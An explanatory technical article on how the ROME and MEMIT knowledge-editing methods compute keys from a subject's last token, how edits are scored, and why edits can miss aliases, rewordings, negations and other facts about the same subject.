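# How ROME and MEMIT attach an edit to a subject's name, and why the edit can miss aliases and rewordings

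## What a fact edit is and how it is scored

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing one fact in a trained language model by altering some of its weights, without retraining it. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica. After the edit, the model completes the prompt used for the edit, "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", with "Antarctica". But an edit of this kind frequently fails when "Republic of Slovenia" replaces "Slovenia" in the prompt.

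ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) are editing methods published in 2022 by largely the same researchers. ROME writes one fact into one layer of the model, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can edit many facts at once. Both treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Slovenia, belongs to the continent, Europe), and replace only the object. The edit links the subject's name to the new object, but doesn't link the object back to the subject. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced ROME, points out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same sentence in reverse need two separate edits.

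### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 splits "Slovenia" into "Sloven" and "ia", so "ia" is the last subject token. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 of them. A layer doesn't overwrite the vector. It adds two contributions:

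h_new = h_old + a + m

The running sum h is the residual stream. The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term m comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the end of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention in these models runs only backwards, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and this causes many of the problems with edits. In "Slovenia belongs to the continent of", the vector at "ia" would be the same if the prompt went on to ask about the capital instead. Adding "Republic of" or even an unrelated sentence before the name changes the vector. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", part of the relation comes before the name, so the wording of that part also affects the vector.

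The MLP has two weight matrices:

m = W σ(W_fc x)

Here x is the token's vector after normalization. The first matrix, W_fc, expands it into a wider vector, σ is a nonlinear function, and the second matrix, W, returns the result to the original width. ROME and MEMIT change only W. At the last subject token, the input to W is called the key, k, and the output is called the value, v. (Llama-style models have an extra gating matrix before W and call W the down-projection, but the rest still applies.) For an edit, ROME averages k over several texts that end in the subject's name.

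### The second matrix as a memory

These vectors are called keys and values because a matrix W can store pairs of them. Suppose the columns of a matrix K are keys and the columns of V are their values. If WK ≈ V, then multiplying W by any stored key returns roughly the right value. This is a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The match is only approximate because the layer handles far more keys than a key has dimensions, so the best W is a least-squares fit to all of them.

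Suppose W holds just two pairs, the key (1, 0) with value v1 and the key (0, 1) with value v2. Multiplying W by (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.8 v1 + 0.6 v2, a blend of the two values, whereas an ordinary database would find no matching key. Yan and colleagues call this fuzzy retrieval, and it is how another name for Slovenia can receive part of an edit.

An edit changes W so that the subject's key returns a new value, v*, while other keys return roughly the same values as before. According to the analysis by Yan and colleagues, the old association stays in the matrix, and the edit adds a value large enough to outweigh it. If "Republic of Slovenia" retrieves only a fraction of that value, the old association can still prevail, and the model will again place the country in Europe.

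Meng and colleagues chose the middle layers and the last subject token using a method they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and ran each prompt three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the normal run to see how much of the probability returned. Vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers had a strong effect, as expected. Unexpectedly, so did vectors at the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, since restoring ten layers of MLP outputs at that token recovered 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. The paper also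 shows exceptions to these averages. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" hardly mattered, but ROME uses the last subject token even in such cases.

### Efficacy, generalization, specificity

Efficacy is success on the prompt used for the edit. Generalization is success on other wordings of the same fact. Specificity, which some papers call locality, means that unrelated facts keep their old answers. Judging an edit requires all three, because a crude method can achieve the first two by changing the answers to unrelated facts too. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on single facts, efficacy reached 100% and generalization 96.6%, but specificity fell to 10.3%.

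Two datasets supply most of the test prompts, and the Bau Lab hosts both. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to write into the model. The older zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) consists of questions with true answers. One record from each:

| | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | What year was Panzer 58 commissioned? |
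| New object | Glasgow (in reality Ankara) | 1958 |
| Rewording | Gazi University is headquartered in | What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58? |
| Specificity prompt | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | When did the wave hill walk off end |

CounterFact and zsRE use different prompts to test specificity. Each CounterFact record has ten, all about neighbors of the subject, meaning other things with the same true object (here, other institutions in Ankara). Each zsRE record has one question about something random, which hardly detects damage. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered the zsRE specificity score only from 24.2 to 23.2, but it lowered the CounterFact score from 78.1 to 40.4.

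Many rewordings in the released data begin with unrelated text, though those in the Gazi University record, as the paper prints it, do not. In a simplified copy on Hugging Face, every rewording for the first nineteen records begins this way, sometimes with only a stray page range or an ellipsis. The first record changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. One of its rewordings reads "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies. Danielle Darrieux, a native", and the other opens with a sentence about an unreleased Nashville album. The edit prompts do not begin with unrelated text.

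A generalization score on CounterFact mixes the effects of two changes, a new wording and new text before the subject's name, so you can't tell from the score alone which one caused a miss. The added text also isn't much like what a user would write. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most editing datasets for putting either nothing in front of the prompt or sentences that don't resemble a real context. The rewordings always keep the subject's name as it was, so an edit could score 100% on all of them and still fail when a prompt uses an alias such as "the Republic of Slovenia".

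Negation is also missing. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and got the new object on 98.2% of CounterFact edit prompts. With "not" added, as in asking what Darrieux's mother tongue is not, the model still gave the new object 69.4% of the time. This is at least partly because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The "not" comes after the name, so the key is identical in both prompts and retrieves the whole edit. Only later processing could use the negation.

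### When does an edit count as a success?

Papers score edits by one of two rules, and scores from different rules are not comparable. Under the comparison rule, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Meng and colleagues scored CounterFact this way, but reversed the rule for specificity, where the old object must remain more probable. Under the generation rule, the model must produce the new object, so no other continuation can be more probable. Meng and colleagues used this rule for zsRE, and Yan and colleagues use it for CounterFact too.

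Suppose that after the edit, the model is given the rewording "Danielle Darrieux, a native" and assigns a probability of 60% to "of", 5% to "English" and 3% to "French" as the next word (these numbers are invented). By the comparison rule, the edit has generalized, because "English" is more probable than "French". But the model will most likely write "of", probably followed by a place, and a reader of that text would see no sign of the edit.

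The comparison rule gives higher scores because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, whereas under the generation rule it competes with the entire vocabulary. For a one-token object, the comparison score can never be lower, because any case that passes the generation rule also passes the comparison rule. Even before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of CounterFact records. The comparison rule also ignores the size of the lead, so an edit can be much weaker on reworded prompts with little change in the success rate. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, success fell only from 100.0% on the edit prompts to 96.4% on rewordings, while the new object's average lead over the old one shrank from 97.9 percentage points to 62.7.

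Those results are from 2022 and used a small model. Liu and colleagues applied both rules to the same edits on newer models. The figures below show MEMIT's efficacy after 2,000 edits, in percent, using exact match of the new object as the generation rule. Wiki-CounterFact and MQuAKE are two other editing datasets.

| Model | Dataset | New object more probable | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CounterFact | 99.6 | 98.2 |
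| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 99.3 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Wiki-CounterFact | 94.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MQuAKE | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Wiki-CounterFact | 90.1 | 58.0 |

The gap between the two scores ranges from 1.4 to 32 points, so no fixed adjustment converts one into the other. These are also the easy cases, because they test the edit on the same prompts used to make it.

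Teacher forcing is a lenient version of the generation rule. The evaluator appends the correct answer to the prompt, runs the model once, and checks the prediction at each position of the answer, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes. The model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake can't cause later ones the way it can in free generation. Teacher forcing has been common enough in this field that *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) explicitly treats free generation as a core metric.

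Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested a corrected implementation of ROME on CounterFact with Llama-2-7b-chat. Efficacy was 99.6% by the field's usual procedure and 83.6% under realistic question answering. Teacher forcing doesn't explain all of that drop, since the realistic setting also puts instructions before the question, lets the model decide when to stop, and has another language model judge the answer. In separate tests on Llama-3-8B, with questions from ordinary question-answering datasets, switching only from teacher forcing to free generation lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7%, or from 93.0% to 85.1% with instructions before the question. Letting the model run until it stopped by itself lowered the score much more, from 95.4% to 47.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going, for example repeating Wilhelm Conrad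 Röntgen's name over and over or adding something false.

Running on like that is a defect, but a different one from failing to trigger the edit. Free generation cut off at the length of the answer is probably the fairest test of whether an alias or a rewording triggers the edit.

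## Computing the key from the last subject token

An edit starts from a prompt and a subject. In *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the code that Meng, Bau and colleagues released in 2022, a request has three parts, such as the prompt "{} plays the sport of", the subject "LeBron James" and the new object "football". The braces mark the place of the name, so the user decides which words count as the subject. For the Slovenia edit, the prompt would be "{} belongs to the continent of". Computing the key then takes five steps:

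1. Insert the name into the prompt, split the text into tokens and find the last subject token. In Llama 2 this is "ia".
2. Run the unedited model on the text.
3. In the layer you want to edit, record the vector that enters W, the second MLP matrix, at the last subject token. With no prefix, this vector is the bare key.
4. Put a prefix in front of the prompt and repeat the first three steps. Do the same for every other prefix.
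5. Average the recorded vectors. The result is the averaged key, k*, to which the edit will attach the new value.

Computing the key takes one short run of the model per prefix and no training. The key doesn't depend on the new object, so moving Slovenia to Asia would use the same key as moving it to Antarctica. Changing Slovenia's capital would also use that key, as long as the prompt still began with the country's name.

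### The formula

In GPT-2 XL, the key at a given layer is

k = σ(W_fc γ(a + h))

Here h is the residual stream at the last subject token after the previous layer, a is what the current layer's attention adds to it, and γ normalizes the sum. W_fc and σ are the first MLP matrix and the nonlinearity, as before. Information about other tokens can reach the key through a and through h, which contains the attention outputs of all earlier layers.

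GPT-J runs the attention and the MLP of a layer side by side, so the MLP doesn't see that layer's attention output. For this model Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT, drop the a:

k = σ(W_fc γ(h))

The rest of the name still influences the key through h, except in the first layer. There, h is the last token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up before any processing. An edit to Gazi University in that layer would therefore have the same key as an edit to any other name ending in the token "University". Neither ROME nor MEMIT edits GPT-J that early.

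In Llama-style models, the gating matrix adds another factor to the formula. Recording the input to W is simpler than recomputing it, and the ROME code records it for every model.

The averaged key is

k* = (1/N) Σ k(x_j + s)

where s is the subject's name, x_j is the j-th of N prefixes, and k(x_j + s) is the key at the end of the combined text. Averaging keeps what the keys have in common, while the parts that vary from prefix to prefix partly cancel out. The result is usually a vector that the model wouldn't produce for any single text, including the edit prompt. How much this helps is a separate question, which needs its own tests.

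MEMIT needs a key for each layer it edits. It edits the layers from lowest to highest and recomputes the keys after each change, because new weights in one layer alter the vectors that reach the next. In GPT-J, for example, MEMIT computes the key for layer 4 after writing part of the edit into layer 3.

### Prefixes in the papers and in the code

The ROME paper and the ROME code differ in three ways that matter to anyone trying to reproduce a key.

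The simplest is the number of prefixes. In the main text, Meng and colleagues describe sampling 50 random token sequences, 2 to 10 tokens long, from the model itself. The MEMIT paper gives the defaults as only 20 prefixes, ten of length 5 and ten of length 10. The code also puts an empty prefix first, so with these defaults the bare key is one of 21 vectors in the average.

Generated prefixes are often fragments. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) includes examples such as "Therefore, I like." and "He is a.", each followed by the edit prompt. The code generates the prefixes once per session and reuses them for every edit. A new session produces new prefixes and a slightly different k*. Recomputing the exact k* later requires the original prefixes, so it's worth saving them with the edited weights.

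The MEMIT paper mentions random prefixes but doesn't give their number or length. According to Park and colleagues, each prefix begins with a word from a small fixed set, such as "The", "Therefore", "Because", "I" or "You", and the model generates the rest. Some versions of the ROME code use the same five words.

The next difference is easier to overlook. In the formula above, the text stops at the subject's name. The code instead places each prefix before the whole edit prompt, which is also how Gupta and colleagues write the formula. If the prompt begins with the name, this changes nothing, because words after the name can't affect the key. But take the CounterFact prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". With the prefix "On this day.", the two versions compute the key from different texts:

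- Formula in the paper: "On this day. Gazi University"
- Code: "On this day. The headquarters of Gazi University"

In the code's version, "The headquarters of" comes before the name in all 21 texts, so averaging can't remove the phrase's influence. The rewording "Gazi University is headquartered in" lacks those words, which is partly why its key will differ from k*.

Gupta and colleagues found that the released ROME code uses the averaged key k* in one part of the formula for the weight change and the bare key in others, whereas the ROME paper uses k* throughout. The two keys are close enough for most facts that this does little harm, but for some the mismatch made the weight change so large that a single edit broke the model, which then repeated one word over and over. Using the same key everywhere eliminated those extreme changes.

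### Which words can change the key

Because attention runs only backwards, nothing after the last subject token can affect the key, however many layers the model has.

Here is what that means for four prompts about the continent of Slovenia, supposing that the first is the edit prompt:

| Prompt | Text that can affect the key | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia belongs to the continent of | Slovenia | The bare key |
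| Slovenia is a country on the continent of | Slovenia | Identical to the bare key |
| The continent that includes Slovenia is | The continent that includes Slovenia | Different |
| Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of | Republic of Slovenia | Different |

In every layer that MEMIT changes, W receives the same vector in the second prompt as in the edit prompt, so the rewording retrieves exactly as much of the edit as the original does. If the model still answers "Europe", the cause must be something that happens after retrieval, such as how later tokens use the value, and a better key wouldn't help.

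The third prompt expresses the same relation but puts part of it before the name. Attention can carry information from "The continent that includes" to the last subject token, which shifts the key. Most questions also put part of the relation before the name, because English question words come first. For example, "Which continent does Slovenia belong to?" has three words before "Slovenia".

In the fourth prompt, the name itself is different. It still ends in the tokens "Sloven" and "ia", so its key starts from the same embedding and will probably be similar. The key for an alias that ends in a different token doesn't share even that starting embedding.

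The rule identifies only which words can change the key. The size of the change depends on the model, the layer and the text, and has to be measured. The rule still helps in designing tests. A test can isolate the effect of new wording on an edit by starting every rewording with the subject's name, which holds the key fixed. Many CounterFact rewordings instead start with unrelated sentences, which change the key. Chat software also changes it by putting markers, and often a system prompt, before the user's first word. If an edit's key was computed from plain text, that exact key will hardly ever occur in a conversation.

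The model multiplies W by a key at every token it processes, so the edit takes effect wherever a key is similar to k*, whether or not the text mentions the subject.

### Why the last subject token?

The last subject token is the first position where the whole name is available, and no later text has mixed in. One token earlier, at "Sloven", the word could still become "Slovenia" or "Slovenian".

Causal tracing supports this choice, with the exceptions described in section 1. For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts and again found strong effects at the last subject token, this time including the attention in the earliest layers. They suggest that this early attention recognizes the name and gathers its tokens into one vector, which the MLPs in the following layers use to look up facts. If so, the key is a kind of summary of the name, and "Republic of" changes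 what goes into the summary.

An alternative is to compute the key from the last token of the prompt, which comes after both the subject and the relation. That key could distinguish a prompt about Slovenia's continent from one about its capital. *Everything Is Editable* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested both positions on KEBench, a dataset of questions and paraphrases. Moving from the last subject token to the last prompt token cut ROME's accuracy from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on paraphrases. MEMIT's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 37.6% on the original questions and from 64.3% to 27.1% on paraphrases.

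At the last subject token, ROME was 88% as accurate on paraphrases as on the original questions. At the last prompt token, it was only 54% as accurate. The larger relative loss on paraphrases makes sense because a key from the end of a question depends on every word in it. That doesn't explain why accuracy also fell so far on the original questions, but the choice of layer may partly explain it. Causal tracing found the middle layers important at the last subject token and the late layers important at the end of the prompt, so a method that still edited the middle layers after the move would be less likely to work. The test is therefore good evidence against moving ROME or MEMIT to the last prompt token without other changes, but weaker evidence against using that token in general.

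Deng and colleagues took the result as a reason to stop computing the key from the subject. A long free-form answer has no single subject to locate, and a key from the middle of a question contains no information about the words after it. Their method, UnKE, edits at the question's last token, but it retrains a whole transformer layer, including attention, instead of changing one matrix.

### Which layer to edit

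By default, ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of GPT-J. MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 of the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. All of these choices are based on causal tracing.

For GPT-J, the researchers also restored one vector at the last subject token, as in ordinary causal tracing, while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. In the early layers this removed much of the benefit of restoring the vector, so that benefit must have depended on the MLPs. The effect shrank after layer 8. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way hardly mattered. The researchers therefore chose to edit the range of layers where the MLPs made the most difference. When they tried other sets of layers, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while editing late MLPs gave considerably worse results.

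This seems to support causal tracing only coarsely, because it compares a good region with a bad one. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found essentially no such relationship. They concluded that causal tracing doesn't reveal which MLP layer would be best to edit. Deng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by running MEMIT on five layers at a time, starting at different depths. The starting depth barely affected MEMIT's success rate on CounterFact.

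A plausible explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough value written at any of many layers can outweigh the old association, wherever the model originally stored the fact. Later attention must still pick up the value and carry it to the end of the prompt. A very late layer leaves little opportunity for that, which would fit the poor results that Meng and colleagues got from late MLPs. It fits less well with the flat curve that Deng and colleagues report, and the two results remain hard to reconcile.

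For a new model, causal tracing can suggest a range of layers, but trial edits should determine which layer to edit. Those trials need to test rewordings as well as edit prompts, because an edit in a deeper layer can remain effective on the edit prompt while losing generalization to rewordings.

### One key for every fact about a subject

The key identifies a subject rather than a fact, so "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia has its capital in" have exactly the same key. Two edits with these prompts would require W to return two different values for the same input, which no matrix can do.

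The MEMIT paper's conditions on a batch of edits don't prevent this. They rule out two requests that share both subject and relation but have different objects, such as Michael Jordan playing both baseball and soccer. They allow one edit to Jordan's sport and another to his nationality, though the two edits' keys may well be identical.

Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested MEMIT on edits that share a subject. They built a set of 100 false facts about John Smith, with prompts such as "John Smith's father is", and a second set with the same relations and objects but 100 different subjects. MEMIT's efficacy hardly depended on how many facts it edited at once when the subjects differed, but when every fact was about John Smith, efficacy dropped sharply at two facts and was below 50% at ten.

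A simplified calculation shows why. Leave aside the part of the method that protects old associations, and suppose that two edits have the same key k but the values v1 and v2. The least-squares solution minimizes

‖Wk − v1‖² + ‖Wk − v2‖²

and the minimum is at Wk = (v1 + v2)/2. Each fact gets half of its own value, mixed with half of another. With 100 facts, it gets a hundredth.

If this explanation is correct, the conflict should ease when all the edits to one subject share a value. Dong and colleagues' fix, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value vector that makes the model produce the right object for every edited relation of that subject. This can work because later layers can draw different answers from the same vector, depending on the rest of the prompt. The table shows efficacy in percent for 100 simultaneous edits.

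| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | MEMIT-Merge, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |

Merging the values roughly doubles efficacy, but many edits still fail, perhaps because one vector can't encode 100 facts. With smaller groups, MEMIT-Merge stayed above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT had dropped to around 50%. Fine-tuning, which doesn't use keys, did about as well with one subject as with many (52% against 47% on GPT-J). This suggests that the John Smith facts weren't harder in themselves.

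Specificity scores don't reveal the conflict. MEMIT's specificity was between 98% and 100% on the single-subject set, higher than on the set with different subjects, because edits that fail also leave the model's other answers unchanged.

Making the edits one after another doesn't avoid the problem. ROME requires W to return the new value for k*, so a second edit with the same key replaces the first value, and no term in the method preserves the first new object. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sequences of edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. The first edit's score was much lower when the last edit in the sequence had the same subject than when the subjects differed. In a separate experiment with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys of two edits to the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning that the vectors pointed in almost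 the same direction.

CounterFact can hardly reveal this weakness, since it averages only 1.1 records per subject. Duan and colleagues built the S²RKE benchmark to test for it, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each. ROME, MEMIT and the closely related PMET all did substantially worse when every edit concerned the same subject. Three methods of other kinds showed little difference, though they were also less effective overall.

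The conflict is worst when every prompt begins with the name. Words before the name move the keys apart, and Dong and colleagues found that, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, efficacy rose with the average distance between the keys in a batch. Grouping the requests by subject and giving each group a merged value is better than putting the relation before the name, which would tie each edit more closely to one wording.

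Even a single edit affects the subject's other facts. After an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica, the prompt "Slovenia has its capital in" retrieves just as much of the new value as the edit prompt does, though the model should still answer "Ljubljana". CounterFact's specificity prompts don't test this, because they all concern other subjects. Since the key doesn't distinguish the two prompts, the new value has to change the answer to one without changing the answer to the other.

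## Writing the new value and solving for the weight change

The key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the value has to encode both the relation and the new object. For Slovenia, ROME needs a vector v* that makes the model complete "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Antarctica" when W returns it at the last subject token. No formula gives v*, because every later layer helps turn it into a prediction, so ROME searches for it with the model's weights frozen. It then solves for a weight change that makes W return v*.

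*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) describes the same two stages in MEMIT and PMET. The methods differ in which vector they search for. ROME searches for the output of one MLP, PMET for the attention and MLP outputs together, and MEMIT for the whole residual stream after the last layer it edits.

### Searching for v*

The search is ordinary gradient descent, except that it adjusts one vector instead of the weights. Each step goes like this:

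1. Run the model on the edit prompt with a prefix in front.
2. In the edited layer, replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Record the probability of the new object at the end of the prompt.
4. Do the same with the other prefixes and compute the loss.
5. Move z in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss is

L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z(o* | x_j + p) + β KL( P_z(· | p') ‖ P(· | p') )

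Here p is the edit prompt, x_j is the j-th prefix and o* is the new object. P_z denotes the model's predictions with z in place, and P denotes the unmodified model's predictions. The average of −log P_z is small only if the new object is probable after every prefix. For a single prompt, −log P_z is about 3 when the new object has a probability of 5% and about 0.05 when it has a probability of 95%.

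The other term, a KL divergence, protects the subject's remaining properties. It measures how far one set of predictions is from another and is zero when they match. ROME computes it on a second prompt, p', of the form "Slovenia is a". If the trial vector stops the model from continuing this prompt with "country" or something similar, the loss goes up. β sets how much this term counts toward the loss.

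This penalty doesn't always prevent the problem it addresses, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL attribute the Sega video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft. In one continuation, the edited model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office. In another, it still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game, but from a studio run by a former Microsoft employee. GPT-J, the larger model, still described it as a game after the same edit.

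"Slovenia is a" is a good prompt for the penalty because it starts with the name, so it has the same key as the edit prompt and will retrieve the new value just as strongly. But the penalty covers only the next word after that one prompt. The loss has no term for the capital, so the model will still answer "Ljubljana" only if the search happens not to change that answer.

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues run the search for at most 20 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and stop early if the loss reaches 0.05. Since the penalty can't be negative, a search that stops early has raised the new object's probability to at least 95%, taken as a geometric mean over the prefixed prompts. Because the probability is this high, a prompt that retrieves only part of the value may still produce "Antarctica". The whole edit takes about two seconds on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card.

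The settings don't carry over from model to model. The ROME paper gives β as 100 for GPT-2 XL, while the MEMIT paper lists a value 1,600 times smaller, 0.0625, among ROME's defaults for GPT-J. To reproduce an edit, you need the β from the configuration file used to make it.

The prefixes have a different role here than in computing the key. Every run of the search places z itself at the last subject token, regardless of the key the prefix would have produced there. The search therefore makes the value robust to differences in how later layers process it, but it assumes perfect retrieval and never tests the half-strength value that an alias might retrieve. An edit can reach 95% on all the prefixed prompts during the search and still fail on one of them after the weight change, because that prompt's key retrieves too little of the value.

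### ROME's formula for the weight change

ROME now has k* and v* and needs a new matrix Ŵ with Ŵk* = v*. A great many matrices satisfy this equation. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 dimensions, and the equation fixes what Ŵ does in only one direction. ROME picks the matrix that best preserves the stored associations, which means minimizing

‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

where the columns of K and V are the old keys and values.

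The derivation assumes that the original W is the least-squares fit to those old pairs, so that WKK^T = VK^T. With the extra condition, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

ŴKK^T = VK^T + Λk*^T

where Λ is a column vector still to be found. Subtracting one equation from the other removes V. Writing C for KK^T leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*^T, or

Ŵ = W + Λ(C^-1 k*)^T

Multiplying both sides by k* and setting the result equal to v* determines Λ, and the complete formula is

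Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C^-1 k*)^T / ((C^-1 k*)^T k*)

The weight change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. The edit adds a multiple of the column, v* − Wk*, to the layer's output, and the row determines that multiple for each key.

The formula works without a list of everything the layer has stored, which nobody has, because the old values have dropped out and the old keys appear only in C, the covariance matrix. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The keys come from every token, not only those that end names. Editors can reuse the estimate for every later edit to the same layer. The overall scale of C doesn't affect ROME's edit, because doubling C halves both the numerator and the denominator.

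A trained W is probably not exactly the least-squares fit to some set of facts, but the formula doesn't require it to be. If we define the old values as whatever W returns now, V = WK, then W fits them perfectly and the same algebra applies. Under this definition, ROME chooses the matrix that returns v* for k* while changing the layer's outputs on ordinary text as little as possible, in total squared error. That total can be small even if the edit changes the output for some keys a lot, because keys unlike most of those from Wikipedia contribute almost nothing to it.

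### What another key receives

Now suppose that a prompt with an alias or a different lead-in produces the key k'. Multiplying the edited matrix by k' gives

Ŵk' = Wk' + s (v* − Wk*), with s = k'^T C^-1 k* / (k*^T C^-1 k*)

The number s is the retrieved share. For k', the edited layer returns its old output plus s times the change that the edit makes at k*. If k' is close enough to k* that the old outputs Wk' and Wk* nearly agree, a share of 0.5 puts the new output about halfway between the old value and the new one. The later layers aren't linear, so "Antarctica" doesn't necessarily get half its probability. A half-strength value might be enough to produce the new answer for one fact but not for another.

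The numerator of s is the whitened similarity. It is a dot product like the one in the ordinary cosine, except that multiplying by C^-1 shrinks the directions in which keys from ordinary text are large. If nearly every key is large in some direction, sharing that direction is weak evidence that two keys belong to the same subject.

A small example with two dimensions shows the effect. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and don't come from a model. Let C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary keys are larger in the first dimension, and let k* = (2, 1). Then C^-1 k* = (0.5, 1), and the denominator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. For k' = (2, 0) the numerator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 1, so the retrieved share is 0.5, although the cosine between the two keys is 0.89. Replacing C with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, would raise the share to 4/5 = 0.8. The same calculation for two more keys:

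| Key | Cosine with k* | Retrieved share | Share with C = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), which is k* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| (1, 2) | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the edit, though one has twice the other's cosine with the edited key. So a high cosine between the keys of "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" doesn't guarantee that the alias retrieves most of the edit. You would have to measure real covariance matrices to know whether they magnify small differences between prompts the way this one does.

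The share in the last row is above 1. Shares in a real model can also exceed 1, and they can be negative. Because the share is linear in k', if k* is the plain average of 21 keys, the shares of those keys average exactly 1. Some of the prefixed prompts receive more than the full change and others less. The bare key is one of the 21, and the formula doesn't require its share to be near 1.

### Many edits at once

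MEMIT replaces ROME's exact condition with a compromise. In each layer it minimizes the squared error over the new associations and the old ones together:

Σ_new ‖Ŵk_i − v_i‖² + Σ_old ‖Ŵk_i − v_i‖²

According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), thousands of exact conditions would probably conflict with one another or badly damage the model. The solution for the weight change is

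Δ = R K^T (C_0 + KK^T)^-1

The columns of K are now the keys of the new edits, and each column of R is the change in output that one edit requires. C_0 is λ times the average of kk^T over ordinary text. Its scale matters here, unlike in ROME, because C_0 is added to KK^T. You can think of λ as the number of old associations that MEMIT is meant to preserve. Meng and colleagues set it to 15,000 for GPT-J, so in a batch of 10,000 edits the new facts make up 40% of the total weight.

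With a single edit, the formula simplifies and the difference from ROME becomes visible. Let r be the change that the edit asks for. A key k' then receives

r × k'^T C_0^-1 k* / (1 + k*^T C_0^-1 k*)

This is ROME's retrieved share except for the 1 in the denominator, which keeps even the edit's own key from receiving the whole change. In the two-dimensional example, with C_0 = diag(4, 1), the key k* receives 2/3 and (2, 0) receives 1/3, so the ratio between them is still one half. For one edit in one layer, MEMIT's softer constraint weakens the edit by the same factor for all keys, so an alias's share doesn't increase relative to the original name's. In a batch, each key also receives part of the change from other edits whose keys resemble it.

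If C is the plain average of kk^T over the keys used to estimate it, the average of k^T C^-1 k over those keys equals the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. Dividing by λ gives about 1.09, so a typical key would receive 1.09/2.09, or about 52%, of the change intended for it in one layer. This estimate of the loss is rough because the averaged key of a name may not be typical.

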